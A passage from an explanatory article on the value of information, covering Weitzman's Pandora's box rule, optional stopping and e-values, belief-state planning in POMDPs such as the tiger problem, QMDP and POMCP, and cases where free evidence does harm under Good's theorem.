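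Weitzman's rule gives each box a reservation price, the value z at which the average amount by which the prize exceeds z equals the fee. For alpha, 15 = 0.5 × (100 − z), so z = 70. For omega, 20 = 0.2 × (240 − z), so z = 140. The searcher opens the box with the highest reservation price first and stops once the best prize found is higher than every remaining reservation price. The company therefore develops omega first, stops if it saves 240, which is more than 70, and develops alpha if omega saves nothing.

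This plan is worth 78, while starting with alpha is worth 75. If the company started with alpha, it would always go on to develop omega too, because even a saving of 100 is below omega's price of 140. Starting with omega avoids alpha's fee of 15 one time in five. With delays and interest included, Weitzman's figures are 56.3 for omega first and 55.9 for alpha first.

A box's reservation price does not depend on its lower prizes. Alpha's would still be 70 if its worse result were 0 instead of 55. A box is worth opening early for its chance of a prize good enough to end the search, so it can be right to open a risky box before one with a higher average prize.

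*Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) describes a later interpretation by Kleinberg and colleagues. An investor pays the fee for each box and, if the searcher chooses that box's prize, receives any part of it above the box's reservation price. The investor breaks even under Weitzman's rule, so the searcher in effect has free boxes with capped prizes. Alpha's capped prize is 70 or 55, averaging 62.5, and omega's is 140 or 0. The better of the two is worth 0.2 × 140 + 0.8 × 62.5 = 78 on average, which is the most any plan can achieve.

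If every box may contain the same prize, the rule simplifies to opening the box with the highest probability of success per unit of cost. *Pandora's Regret* (Flores, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to a doctor looking for the cause of a patient's symptoms. Suppose one condition has probability 0.5 and a test that costs 10, and another has probability 0.3 and a test that costs 3. On average, testing for the more likely condition first costs 10 + 0.5 × 3 = 11.5, while testing for the other first costs 3 + 0.7 × 10 = 10.

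Weitzman warned that his rule does not generalise easily. If the company could develop only one technology, it should choose alpha. If the boxes' contents are related, opening one also provides information about the others, and the best order can become very complicated. *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) shows that reservation prices remain optimal for many searchers who learn about the sources as they go. *Pandoras box* lets the searcher take a box without opening it, and in that case no rule that ranks boxes by a single number is optimal in general.

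### Stopping when one likes

An ordinary significance test of whether a coin is fair calculates the p-value, the probability that a fair coin would give a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The tester calls the result significant if the p-value is below 5%. This calculation assumes that the tester chose the number of tosses in advance. If the tester instead checks the results five times, at equal intervals, and stops at the first significant one, a fair coin produces a false finding about 14% of the time. With ten checks, it does so about 19% of the time.

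Testing repeatedly as the data come in raises the chance of wrongly concluding that a fair coin is biased. The gap between heads and tails typically grows in proportion to the square root of the number of tosses, and so does the gap needed for significance. But the actual gap will eventually exceed any fixed multiple of that square root by chance, so a tester who keeps tossing until the result is significant will always succeed in the end, even though the coin is fair.

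The Bayesian reply is that the tester's plans are not evidence about the coin. Suppose someone reports nine heads and three tails. If they had planned to toss 12 times, the p-value for a bias towards heads is 0.073. If they had planned to stop at the third tail, it is 0.033, so the same tosses are significant at the 5% level only under the second plan. The likelihood ratio for a 70% coin against a fair one is 4.5 either way, because the decision to stop depended only on the tosses already seen and not on which coin was in use. Someone who thought the two coins equally likely beforehand should now give the biased one a probability of 0.82.

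This reply works well for two exact hypotheses, but is less reassuring if the tester starts by treating every possible rate of heads as equally likely. The tester's belief that the coin favours heads then closely follows the ordinary p-value, and by waiting long enough, they can become 97.5% sure that a fair coin favours a particular side. This is consistent with their starting belief, which gave no probability to an exactly fair coin, but it does not protect anyone who thinks the coin may be fair. The encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis* reports that statisticians also disagree about whether to correct an estimate for the rule that ended the data collection.

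One fix is to plan the looks at the data in advance and require stronger evidence at each than a single test would. The O'Brien–Fleming method, common in clinical trials, is very strict at first and relaxes later. With five looks, it requires a result about 4.6 standard errors from zero at the first and about 2.0 at the last, which keeps the overall rate of false findings at 5%.

Other methods use a property of Wald's ratio to let the tester look after every observation and stop at any time. If the coin is fair, each toss multiplies the ratio by 1.4 or 0.6 with equal probability, so on average the ratio stays the same. It therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and plays a fair game. The gambler's chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1/20, since otherwise a gambler who quit at 20 would profit on average from a fair game. A tester who calls the coin biased only when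 the ratio reaches 20 will therefore call a fair coin biased at most 5% of the time, however often they look and whatever their reason for stopping.

The tester usually does not know which bias to test for, but can average the likelihood ratios for many possible biases, since a mixture of fair games is also fair. If every rate of heads from 0 to 1 gets equal weight, the averaged ratio after h heads in n tosses is 2ⁿ / ((n + 1) × C(n, h)), where C(n, h) is the number of ways to arrange the heads. With 62 tosses fixed in advance, an ordinary test for bias in either direction needs 40 heads for significance at 5%. The averaged ratio is only 2.1 at 40 heads and passes 20 at 44, so a test that allows stopping at any point needs four more heads.

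The same construction gives an estimate that stays valid over time. The tester runs such a test against every possible rate of heads and, after each toss, keeps the rates not yet rejected. With probability at least 95%, the true rate is never rejected, so the tester can stop at any moment and report the remaining range. Herbert Robbins and his colleagues developed these "confidence sequences" in the late 1960s. More recent work extends the approach through e-values, which are nonnegative measures of evidence that average at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. Multiplying e-values from successive independent experiments gives another e-value, so a researcher can see one experiment's results before deciding whether to run another, without losing the guarantee.

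## Planning over beliefs, from 1960

Wald's tester observes a coin that does not change. Many agents, however, act on the system they are trying to understand, so each action affects both what happens next and what they can learn. In 1960 Alexander Feldbaum, a Soviet control engineer, began publishing a theory of "dual control" for this case. The control is dual because each signal both steers the system and produces a response from which the controller can learn how the system works.

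Suppose a room is 3 degrees too cold and its heating dial has lost its markings. Turning the dial right by u degrees is equally likely to warm or cool the room by u. Each minute, the controller incurs a penalty equal to the square of the temperature error. After a turn of u, the expected penalty for the next minute is ((3 − u)² + (3 + u)²) / 2 = 9 + u², so leaving the dial alone is best for that minute. But leaving it alone gives the controller no information, so the same reasoning applies every minute, and the penalty over ten minutes totals 90. A turn of 0.1 raises the expected penalty for the first minute to 9.01. If the thermometer is precise enough to show the change, the controller can then tell which way to turn and avoid any further penalty.

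If the temperature also drifts randomly by about a degree a minute, the effect of a 0.1 turn is too small to distinguish from the noise. A turn of 1 lets the controller identify the right direction 84% of the time and adds 1 to the expected cost. A turn of 2 lets it do so 98% of the time but adds 4 to the expected cost. To choose between them, the controller has to measure the benefits of steering and learning on the same scale.

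### The belief as the state

In 1965, the Swedish control theorist Karl Johan Åström published the key step, which was to treat the agent's belief as the state. An agent may not know where the tiger is, but it always knows the probability it assigns to each possible location. The belief state is therefore fully visible to the agent, and the standard methods for planning in a fully visible world apply. Each action leads from the current belief to one of a few later beliefs, one for each possible observation, and the agent can calculate the probability of each.

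The reward for taking an action at a belief is the average of that action's rewards in the possible states, weighted by the belief. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, admit that this looks strange, because the agent seems to be rewarded merely for believing that things are good. But Bayes' rule fixes the belief, so the agent cannot simply adopt a more optimistic one. This defence assumes that the agent's model of the world is correct.

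Let Vₙ(b) be the most that an agent with belief b can expect to earn in its n remaining moves, with V₀ = 0. Then

Vₙ(b) = maxₐ { r(b, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | b, a) Vₙ₋₁(bₐₒ) }.

Here r(b, a) is the expected reward of action a, and bₐₒ is the belief after taking action a and observing o. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. This is the Bellman equation written for beliefs. It has no separate term for learning. An observation matters only because it changes the agent's belief, and so which action the agent will then prefer.

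The table applies the equation to the repeated tiger game, without discounting. It gives the best expected total when the agent's belief in the likelier side is 0.50 (after no sounds), 0.85 (after one sound) or 0.97 (after two agreeing sounds).

| Moves left | Belief 0.50 | Belief 0.85 | Belief 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 6.7 |
| 2 | −2.0 | 3.7 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 6.6 |

With one move left and a belief of 0.50 or 0.85, listening has a negative expected reward, but opening a door is worse. With two moves left and a belief of 0.85, listening gives a direct reward of −1. There is a 74.5% chance that the sound agrees with the previous one, which raises the belief to 0.97, where opening the better door is worth 6.7. Otherwise the belief falls back to 0.50, and the last move is worth −1. The total is −1 + 0.745 × 6.7 − 0.255 × 1 = 3.7. With three moves left, listening is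 worth 2.7 even at a belief of 0.50, though its direct reward is still −1.

Kaelbling and colleagues point out that with two moves left, the best plan never starts by opening a door. Opening one moves the tiger, so the agent would have to make its last move without knowing where the tiger is. Listening first and opening a door at the end does at least as well.

### Why the best value is a convex function

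In a 1973 paper in *Operations Research*, Richard Smallwood and Edward Sondik showed how to solve the equation exactly for a limited number of moves. Beliefs vary continuously, so a planner cannot list them all, but it can list plans. A complete plan specifies an action now, an action for each observation that may follow, and so on to the end. Each plan has one expected total if the tiger is on the left and another if it is on the right. The plan's value at belief p is the average of these two totals, weighted by p, so plotting the value against p gives a straight line.

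The best value at each belief is the height of the highest line there. The resulting curve is made of straight pieces and is convex, meaning it only bends upward. With one move left in the tiger game, the curve has three pieces. It falls from 10 to −1 as the belief that the tiger is on the left rises from 0 to 0.10, stays flat until 0.90, then climbs back to 10. With two moves left, it has five pieces. With three hidden states, the lines become planes and the curve becomes a bowl with flat facets. Kaelbling and colleagues note that if the game never ends, the value function is still convex but may have infinitely many pieces.

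Because the value function is convex, the value of information is never negative. This extends Ramsey's argument from a single bet to a sequence of later choices. The possible beliefs of an agent that sees the observation after an action average out, weighted by their probabilities, to the belief of an agent that does not see it. Convexity means that the average value of those possible beliefs is at least the value of the average belief, so the agent that sees the observation cannot expect to do worse.

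The shape of the curve also shows at which beliefs a free sound is useful. Suppose the agent has one move left after hearing it. At a belief of 0.50, the sound moves the agent to 0.85 on either side, and both points lie on the flat part of the curve, so the sound is worth nothing. At 0.85, the sound moves the agent either back to 0.50 or up to 0.97, which is past the corner at 0.90, so the sound is worth 5.7.

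### The best plan for the tiger

In the best plan that Kaelbling and colleagues found for the repeated game, with later rewards discounted, the agent listens until it has heard one sound two more times than the other, so it needs only a counter to follow the plan. Although the planning covers a continuum of beliefs, the resulting plan fits in a small diagram of a few positions with an arrow for each sound.

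The plan has the form of Wald's sequential test. Each sound multiplies or divides the likelihood ratio by 0.85/0.15 = 5.7. The agent stops when the ratio reaches 32 or 1/32, and is then wrong 3% of the time.

When hearing is only 65% reliable, a sound multiplies the ratio by just 1.9, and the best plan waits for a lead of five. The agent then listens about 15 times per round instead of 2.7, and opens a door at a belief of 0.957 instead of 0.970. Opening a door yields 5.2 on average, which is less than the agent loses by listening, so the average round is a loss. The agent cannot leave the game, though, and listening forever would lose 1 per move, compared with about 0.6 under this plan.

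With the original hearing accuracy, a lead of three yields 5.2 in the one-shot game and a lead of two yields 4.0. In the repeated game a lead of two is better, because time spent on one round delays the next. Even without discounting, it yields 1.08 per move, compared with 0.98 for a lead of three.

### Why looking one step ahead is not enough

Suppose the agent may also leave the one-shot game with a reward of 0. Opening a door is then worthwhile only if the agent's belief that the door is safe exceeds 0.909. A single sound brings this belief to at most 0.85, so the agent would leave whatever it heard, and the sound has no value. An agent that considers one observation at a time therefore leaves without listening, because listening would reduce its reward by 1.

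If the agent plans to listen twice, the two sounds agree 74.5% of the time, and it then opens a door for an expected reward of 6.7. Otherwise it walks away. This plan is worth 4.97 before the cost of listening and about 3 after it. If the agent can listen as long as it likes, waiting until one door has three more sounds in its favor than the other is worth 5.2 after the cost of listening. The one-step agent correctly calculates the value of one more sound at each belief it reaches, but it never reaches the belief at which another sound would be valuable.

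Practical systems for choosing medical tests or sensors have often used this kind of one-step rule. Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, note that it has no performance guarantee in general. They give an efficient exact method for problems in which the hidden quantities form a chain, each depending directly only on its neighbours, such as the temperature at one spot over successive hours.

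### How quickly exact planning becomes infeasible

With three actions and two possible sounds, the tiger game has 3 complete plans for one move, 27 for two, 2,187 for three and over 14 million for four. Most of them are never the best at any belief, so a planner can discard them before planning further ahead. Only five of the 27 two-move plans are useful, and building three-move plans from those five leaves 75 candidates to compare instead of 2,187.

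Discarding useless plans helps much less in larger problems, because the number of useful plans can grow exponentially. In 1994, Cassandra and colleagues introduced a faster method that searches for beliefs at which the current set of plans falls short of the best value. The largest problem they tested had 23 states, four actions and 11 observations, and took just under half an hour to solve. Four years later, they judged the method impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations.

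Better programming is unlikely to remove the difficulty. In 1987 Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that finding the best plan for a fixed number of moves is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory. No known method solves all such problems quickly. Krause and Guestrin show that even scoring a set of observations can be hard, including in the simple case of one hidden cause and several tests that are independent once the cause is fixed. Scoring the tests can require summing over all combinations of results, and 30 yes-or-no tests have about a billion. Choosing the best tests is believed to be harder still, because a planner would have to repeat that calculation for many candidate sets.

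### The QMDP shortcut

Some approximate planners leave out the value of gathering information. QMDP, for example, assumes that the agent will know the state exactly after its next action. It computes each action's value in each possible state under this assumption, averages those values over the agent's current belief, and chooses the action with the highest average.

In the one-shot tiger game, QMDP gives listening a value of 9, which is the 10 for opening the right door with full knowledge minus the fee of 1. It opens a door only when doing so is worth more than 9, which requires hearing the tiger behind one door three more times than behind the other. In the repeated game, it opens a door at a lead of two. Both plans happen to be optimal, so QMDP's fault does not show up in the tiger problem with its usual numbers.

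The value of 9 for listening does not depend on what the agent hears, so a deaf agent would listen forever, as a greedy one would. If the agent could choose between listening with a penalty of 1 and using a broken device with a penalty of 0.5, it would choose the broken device, with a value of 9.5. If it could wait without penalty, waiting would be worth 10 and opening a door −45. Its belief would stay at 0.5, so it would wait forever. A QMDP agent listens for the tiger only because it assumes it will know everything after one move, and listening has the smallest expected penalty for that move.

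Because QMDP ignores how good the evidence is, it also stops listening at the wrong time. In the repeated game with 65% hearing, it opens a door at a lead of four instead of five, because it assumes that it will see where the tiger goes next, when it actually faces another long, losing round.

Planners of this family would listen in Arora and colleagues' modified tiger game, because listening scores higher than opening a door by the formula in the paper, although Arora and colleagues state that such planners never listen. Their drone example better illustrates the failure to gather information. QMDP assumes that the car's position will be known after any move. It therefore never climbs, because flying to a neighbouring square, which has a penalty of 1 and may find the car, scores slightly higher.

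### Tree search and late rewards

In 2010 David Silver and Joel Veness introduced POMCP, a planner that works only on the belief the agent currently holds and estimates values by simulation. Pokharel (2024), in *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments*, describes how it works. The planner represents its belief as a collection of sampled states, so a state that makes up 85% of the samples has a probability of 0.85. It then repeats these steps until its time runs out:

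1. Draw one state from the collection and pretend that it is the true one.
2. Move down a tree of imagined actions and observations. At each point, take the action with the highest sum of its average reward so far and a bonus that is larger for actions the search has rarely tried.
3. On reaching a new point in the tree, finish the game with random moves.
4. Add the total reward to the running average of every action along the way.

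The agent takes the action with the highest average, observes the real result and plans again. POMCP avoids QMDP's mistake because the choice at each point in the tree depends only on the simulated actions and observations, not on the state drawn in the first step. Simulations in which the agent heard "left" twice form their own branch, where opening the right-hand door has a good average. With enough simulations, the averages reflect the value of listening, without any special rule for it.

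Search by random simulation can need a very large number of simulations to find that gathering information is worthwhile. Pokharel's test problem is a building with two identical hallways. One end of the top corridor gives a reward of 100 and the other a penalty of 100, with the ends swapped between the hallways, and every other move has a penalty of 1. The agent does not know which hallway it is in, but a marker in a short side passage identifies it. After reading the marker, the agent must make at least eight correct moves to collect the reward. With five possible actions, random play produces any given sequence of eight moves about once in 390,000 tries. Most simulations that visit the marker therefore record only the penalties for the detour, and the search stops trying it.

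In 100 runs, POMCP never entered the passage. Its total averaged 4.85, about what guessing between the two ends would give, while the best plan earns 88. When Pokharel placed the agent one step from the marker, POMCP still did badly, averaging −36.

### Bonuses for reducing doubt

Pokharel's remedy is a bonus for reducing entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is one bit for an even chance between two states and zero for certainty. When choosing which action to simulate next, the planner adds to each action's score an amount proportional to the largest drop in entropy below that action in the search tree. The bonus shrinks as an action is simulated more often, so the choice should eventually depend on the estimated rewards. The modified planner almost always went to the marker and averaged 82.35.

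In a slightly longer building, the modified agent averaged 52.66 before discounting, compared with 12.60 for POMCP and 86 for the best plan. After discounting, it earned −0.09 and POMCP earned 5.51, because the modified agent wandered so long that its eventual reward counted for little. Pokharel designed this kind of building to expose POMCP's weakness and tuned each planner separately for it, so the results do not show how the bonus performs elsewhere.

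As in the car-inspection example, the problem is that the bonus rewards removing uncertainty even when that uncertainty doesn't affect the choice. Learning agents rewarded for curiosity have the same weakness.

A bonus can instead measure how much an observation would shorten the task. Arnob and Stein (2024), in *Active Information Gathering for Long-Horizon Navigation Under Uncertainty*, trained a simulated robot to find its way through unfamiliar office buildings, some of which have a room with a map. During training, when the full layout was available, they calculated how much more progress the robot would have made at each step if it had been able to see some unexplored region. A neural network learned to predict this gain from a partial map, and the planner subtracted the prediction from the cost of exploring the region.

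In one type of building, this kind of planner had an average cost of 196.65 with the predicted savings and 310.57 without them. In another, the robot that weighed the map against the detour averaged 228.11, compared with 252.35 for a simple planner with no learning and 257.99 for a planner called Map-seeker. The method needs training buildings that resemble the ones the robot will enter.

### Ignoring observations that matter little

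Laouar, Ho and Sunberg (2026), in *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning*, use the value of information to save computation rather than to encourage information gathering. In one of their test problems, a robot's distance sensors can return about 1.5 million combinations of readings, so two successive sets of readings have more than two trillion possibilities. If each set of readings gets its own branch, a thousand simulations are spread so thinly that the planner searches only a few moves ahead.

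The VOIMCP planner puts two versions of every action in its search tree. One branches on the observation, as POMCP does. The other discards the observation, so all its simulations continue along a single branch. The search reduces the estimated value of the branching version by a fraction κ, so it favors discarding the observation unless using it improves the result by more than that fraction. The planner discards only simulated observations. In the tests, the agent still updated its belief between real moves.

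Ignoring observations under this rule can lower the expected total over d moves by at most

κ × R / (1 − γ) × (1 − γᵈ) / (1 − γ),

where R is the largest possible reward or penalty for one move. The limit shrinks to zero with κ, but it is loose. It equals κ/(1 − γ) times the largest total the agent could ever earn, so with γ = 0.95 and κ = 0.01 it allows a loss of 20% of that total, and with κ = 0.03 a loss of 60%. Limited simulation adds a further error, which shrinks at best in proportion to one over the square root of the number of simulations. In a variant that gradually reduces κ as simulations accumulate, the estimate converges to the true best value.

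Laouar and colleagues tested the planner on tracking a moving target, collecting rocks of unknown quality and catching a moving opponent with the distance sensors. They ran 1,000 trials for each setting, with between 100 and 1,000 simulations per decision. VOIMCP had the highest average reward on all three problems and searched deeper than the version of POMCP they used for comparison. A planner that ignored every imagined observation beat that version of POMCP on the rock problem, so the loss of search depth from branching on noisy observations can outweigh the benefit of anticipating them.

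A planner with an entropy bonus came last on all three problems. This is weaker evidence against such bonuses than it looks, because the researchers tuned VOIMCP but used the parameters the bonus planner's designers recommended. Gradually reducing κ improved VOIMCP's rewards by a further 2.5% to 4.1% at most.

VOIMCP does not help the search discover a valuable observation. If the simulations have not yet found the reward that depends on a marker, both versions of the move towards the marker have equally low estimated values, and the reduction by κ makes the search favour the version that discards what the marker shows. Laouar and colleagues acknowledge this risk for problems in which information is valuable but the search captures its value poorly. Pokharel's hallway is such a problem, and they did not test VOIMCP on it.

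## Cases in which free evidence does harm, from 1974

Good qualified his theorem seven years after publishing it, in the note *A Little Learning Can Be Dangerous* (1974). According to Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information*, Good pointed out that the proof fails when one person decides whether someone else should see more evidence. Suppose Beth faces the earlier two-box problem, and Carl decides whether she sees the test. Beth believes the test is right 80% of the time. Carl agrees with her about the boxes but thinks the test is no better than a coin toss. He expects her to win 6 without it and 5 if she follows it, so he would rather she not see the test, even though it is free. By Beth's own probabilities the test is still worth 2, so the theorem holds for her.

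### Doubting one's own later judgment

A person who doubts how they will reason later is in Carl's position towards their later self. Neth's example is Ann, who may bet on the second of two tosses of a fair coin. A correct call wins 1 and a wrong one loses 2, so at present she prefers not to bet. The first toss doesn't affect the second, but Ann thinks there is a chance, ε, that seeing it will trigger the gambler's fallacy and make her 90% sure that the second will land on the other side. She would then bet, which by her present beliefs loses 0.5 on average. Seeing the first toss is therefore worth −ε/2 to her.

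The same doubt can spoil evidence that is relevant. In a second example the coin has an unknown bias, and after one toss Ann ought to believe with probability 2/3 that the next will land the same way. She can bet modestly, to win or lose 1, or rashly, to win 2 or lose 10. If she revises her beliefs correctly, she makes the modest bet, which is worth 1/3. If she overreacts she makes the rash one, which is worth −2 at the correct belief. Looking pays only if she thinks the chance of overreacting is below 1/7. (Neth supposes that an overreacting Ann becomes 90% sure. The two bets tie at exactly that belief, so she would have to become slightly surer.)

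Good assumed that the agent is certain it will revise its beliefs by Bayes' rule, so neither example refutes his proof. Neth claims that nobody should be certain of this. Even if Ann reasons perfectly every time, her doubt alone is enough to make her avoid the evidence. Neth also proves that any such doubt, however small, makes free evidence harmful in some possible choice, provided that the feared errors are unrelated to which act is really best. But the proof tailors the stakes to the feared error, so it gives little reason to avoid evidence in any particular choice. Neth's everyday cases are more persuasive. They include teachers who grade papers without seeing the names, investors who don't check their shares every day, and patients who decline a blood test because they or their doctors might make too much of a small change.

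### When looking changes the situation

Sometimes gathering evidence changes the value of the available acts. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography can first find out who the villain is. Knowing this would ruin the novel, so the reader prefers to choose without finding out. The usual reply is that this evidence is not free in Good's sense, because it lowers the value of one of the options.

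Looking can also be evidence about the state of the world. In another case from *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a reliable predictor has put $1 in a black box if she predicted that the agent would look out of the window, and $2 in a white box if she predicted that it would not. The agent gives each prediction a probability of 0.5 and may take one box. If it doesn't look, it takes the white box and expects $1. If it looks, it concludes that the predictor foresaw this and takes the black box. Looking doesn't change what is in the boxes, so by the agent's present beliefs the black box is worth only $0.50.

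This calculation uses causal decision theory, which rates an act by what it would bring about. Evidential decision theory rates an act by what the agent should expect after learning that it has performed the act. By that standard, looking is worth about $1 and not looking about $2, so the agent still should not look.

Evidential and causal decision theory differ on whether free evidence does harm in Newcomb's problem. A predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if she foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. The agent may also take an open box that contains $1,000. Suppose the agent can first look inside the closed box. Once it knows the contents, both theories favor taking both boxes, and a predictor who foresaw this will have left the closed box empty. An evidential agent therefore refuses to look, takes only the closed box and expects to get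 nearly $1 million. A causal agent takes both boxes whether or not it looks, so looking does not harm it.

Skyrms argued that the proof of Good's theorem works if each state specifies what every act would cause. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* disputes this and sets out conditions that a repaired proof needs. Under causal decision theory, looking must not affect the chances of the possible answers, and for each answer, an act must be worth the same whether the agent has learned that answer or acts in ignorance of it. A further case shows that these conditions are not enough. A psychologist has worked out which of two boxes the agent would choose without guidance and put $1 in it. A bystander offers a note that names the right box with 90% reliability. An agent that does not read the note is certain to get the dollar, while one that reads it follows it and expects $0.90.

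### Games in which others know who has looked

Information can harm the person who has it because other people react to their having it, even if nobody predicted anything in advance. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* takes an example from Martin Osborne's textbook on game theory. The second player has a steady option that pays 2 in either of two equally likely states, and two gambles, each of which pays 3 in one state and 0 in the other. The first player can play safe and get 1, or trust the second player and get 2 if the second player picks the steady option and 0 otherwise. If the first player plays safe, the second player's payoffs all shrink, say to a tenth.

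When neither player knows the state, a gamble is worth 1.5 to the second player and the steady option is worth 2. The second player picks the steady option, the first player trusts them to do so, and both get 2. If the second player learns the state, and the first player knows they have, the second player will always pick the winning gamble. The first player therefore plays safe, and the second player gets 0.3 instead of 2.

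The information would have been valuable if the second player had obtained it secretly, because the first player would still have trusted them and the second player would have won 3. Good's theorem covers cases where learning changes nothing except what the agent knows, but here it also changes the first player's choice. Wheeler also describes George Akerlof's account of the used-car market, in which buyers who know that dealers can tell good cars from bad ones refuse to pay a good car's price. Dealers have addressed this by certifying cars and offering warranties. In principle, the market could also recover if dealers knew as little as their customers.

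### Two coins and a cautious rule

Good's 1974 note also raised a problem about agents whose beliefs are not exact probabilities. Ahmed and Salow report in *Don't Look Now* that he credited it to the philosophers Isaac Levi and Teddy Seidenfeld. Someone who knows nothing about a coin, for example, may see no reason to settle on one chance of heads, and may represent their belief by a range of probabilities.

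Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and a second coin whose chance of heads, q, could be anything from 0 to 1. The agent sees neither coin and can learn only whether they match. Both land heads with probability q/2 and both land tails with probability (1 − q)/2, so they match with probability 1/2 whatever q is. If the agent learns that they match, its probability that the fair coin landed heads becomes (q/2) / (1/2) = q. If it learns that they differ, the probability becomes 1 − q. Either answer therefore widens the agent's probability for the fair coin from exactly 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1. Statisticians call this dilation.

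The agent is then offered a bet that wins 3 if the fair coin landed heads and loses 1 if it landed tails. At a belief of p the bet is worth 4p − 1, which is 1 before the agent learns anything. Suppose the agent follows gamma-maximin, a cautious rule that rates each act by its lowest expected utility across the range of beliefs and picks the act with the highest rating. Once the agent learns whether the coins match, the bet could be worth as little as −1 whichever answer it gets, so it declines the bet and gets 0. It can foresee this, so it would pay up to 1 to avoid learning the answer.

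| What the agent believes about q | Probability of heads if the coins match | Probability of heads if they differ | Expected result without the answer | Expected result with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q is 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| q is 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.1 |
| q is 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| q could be anything, cautious rule | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 |

Good proved that an agent that is sure of a single value of q either gains from the answer or loses nothing. The answer does harm only if the agent thinks q might be below 0.25 or above 0.75. If the agent knows that q is between 0.3 and 0.7, the bet is worth at least 0.2 after either answer, and the agent still takes it.

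Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, find the same result with two urns that share ten black and ten white marbles in unknown proportions. They compare the agent to a committee whose members each have an exact belief. Every member would want the evidence if they were placing the bet alone. But each foresees that the committee will disagree and fall back on caution, so all of them vote against learning.

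They reply that the cautious rule is at fault. They favor a more permissive one, which rules out an option only if every member rates some other option higher. After either answer the members disagree about the bet, so the agent may accept or decline it. A member who thinks q is 1 therefore cannot predict what the agent will do after learning the answer. For that member, learning is worth 1.5 if the agent bets only when the coins match, and −0.5 if it bets only when they differ. Staying ignorant is worth 1, which is between those values, so the agent may either look or pay a small amount not to.

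Bradley and Steele prove that looking is always permissible under this rule. By Good's theorem, each member has a plan for using the evidence that is at least as good as staying ignorant, and the rule never forbids the acts in that plan. They concede that the rule also allows the agent to pay to stay ignorant, but argue that no plausible rule for imprecise beliefs avoids this. An agent with such beliefs must give up either a complete ranking of its options or the independence axiom, which requires a preference between two gambles to hold when both are mixed with the same chance of a third. Giving up independence is worse, because in some choices it requires the agent to pay to avoid evidence. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein instead count the aversion to information against such theories of ambiguous belief.

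### Aversion to risk

Many people violate the independence axiom even when they know all the probabilities. Ahmed and Salow use a version of a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. In a lottery with 100 tickets, one option pays $5 million on tickets 2 to 11, and the other pays $1 million on tickets 1 to 11. Most people choose the first. If tickets 12 to 100 also pay $1 million under both options, most people switch to the second, which now guarantees $1 million. Suppose they can learn whether the ticket is above 11 before choosing. If it is above 11, the options pay the same. If it is 11 or below, the choice is identical in both versions, so in one version the evidence makes people willing to take the option they rejected beforehand.

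The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a decision rule that allows such preferences. The agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. An expected-utility agent uses the probability itself as the weight, while a risk-averse agent might square it.

Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, gives an example with an agent that weights each increase in payoff by the square of the probability of getting at least that much. Three states have probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Gamble A pays 2, 1 and 0 in them, and gamble B pays −1, 4 and 0. The agent values A at (1/2)² × 1 + (1/6)² × 1 = 0.28 and B at −1 + (5/6)² × 1 + (1/3)² × 4 = 0.14, so it chooses A. Suppose the agent can first learn whether the third state holds. If that state holds, both gambles pay 0. If not, A is worth 1 + (1/3)² × 1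 = 1.11 and B is worth −1 + (2/3)² × 5 = 1.22, so the agent chooses B. Learning first therefore has the same payoffs as choosing B at the start, when the agent values B less than A, so it would pay up to 0.14 to avoid the evidence. An agent that maximises expected utility chooses B either way.

Some philosophers and economists argue that rules like Buchak's must be wrong because it is irrational to pay to avoid free evidence. Ahmed and Salow answer that this assumes what is in dispute. Evidence that falls short of proof can move a belief away from the truth, and someone who dislikes risk may reasonably refuse to take that chance. Neth adds that expected-utility agents such as Ann also pay to avoid evidence. This weakens the objection but does not remove it, because Ann thinks she might reason badly, whereas the risk-averse agent avoids the evidence even though it is certain to reason by its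 own rule.

### A clock without markings

Good's proof also assumes that the agent learns exactly which of several incompatible results occurred. Externalists about evidence, such as the philosopher Timothy Williamson, hold that people can have evidence without being able to tell that they have it. Ahmed and Salow adapt Williamson's example of a clock with no markings, whose single hand points to one of 60 positions. A glance rules out every position except the true one and its two neighbors. If the hand is at 52, the glance leaves 51, 52 and 53. If it is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54. These two results overlap, which violates Good's assumption that the results are incompatible.

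A person can pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the hand's position is odd, or 60 cents for one that returns $1 if it is even. Before looking, the person values each bet at 50 cents and buys neither. If the hand is at 52, a glance narrows the possibilities to two odd positions and one even one, so the person thinks odd has a probability of 2/3, buys that bet and loses. The same happens at every position, so looking guarantees a loss of 60 cents.

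One objection is that people who notice which bet they want could work out that it must lose. Ahmed and Salow change the example so that this reasoning doesn't help. When the position is odd, the clock stays visible slightly longer, long enough to read exactly, but the person can't detect the extra time. A glance now always makes the odd bet look good. That bet wins 40 cents half the time and loses 60 cents the other half, for an average loss of 10 cents.

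Another objection is that a glance should make the true position seem likelier than its neighbors. Ahmed and Salow find that looking still does harm at some bet prices, as long as each neighbor gets a probability above 1/4. Looking helps if the person gives the true position a probability of 0.8 and each neighbor 0.1.

The guaranteed loss also depends on the remaining positions always being centered on the true one. Suppose instead that a glance produces a guess that is equally likely to be right, one place too high, or one place too low. Someone who guesses 52 still gives odd a probability of 2/3, but the odd bet now wins two times in three, for an average gain of about 7 cents. The possible guesses exclude one another, so Good's theorem applies. Whether the clock is a counterexample depends on whether a person's evidence is the guess they can notice or a fact about the clock that they cannot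 fully recognize.

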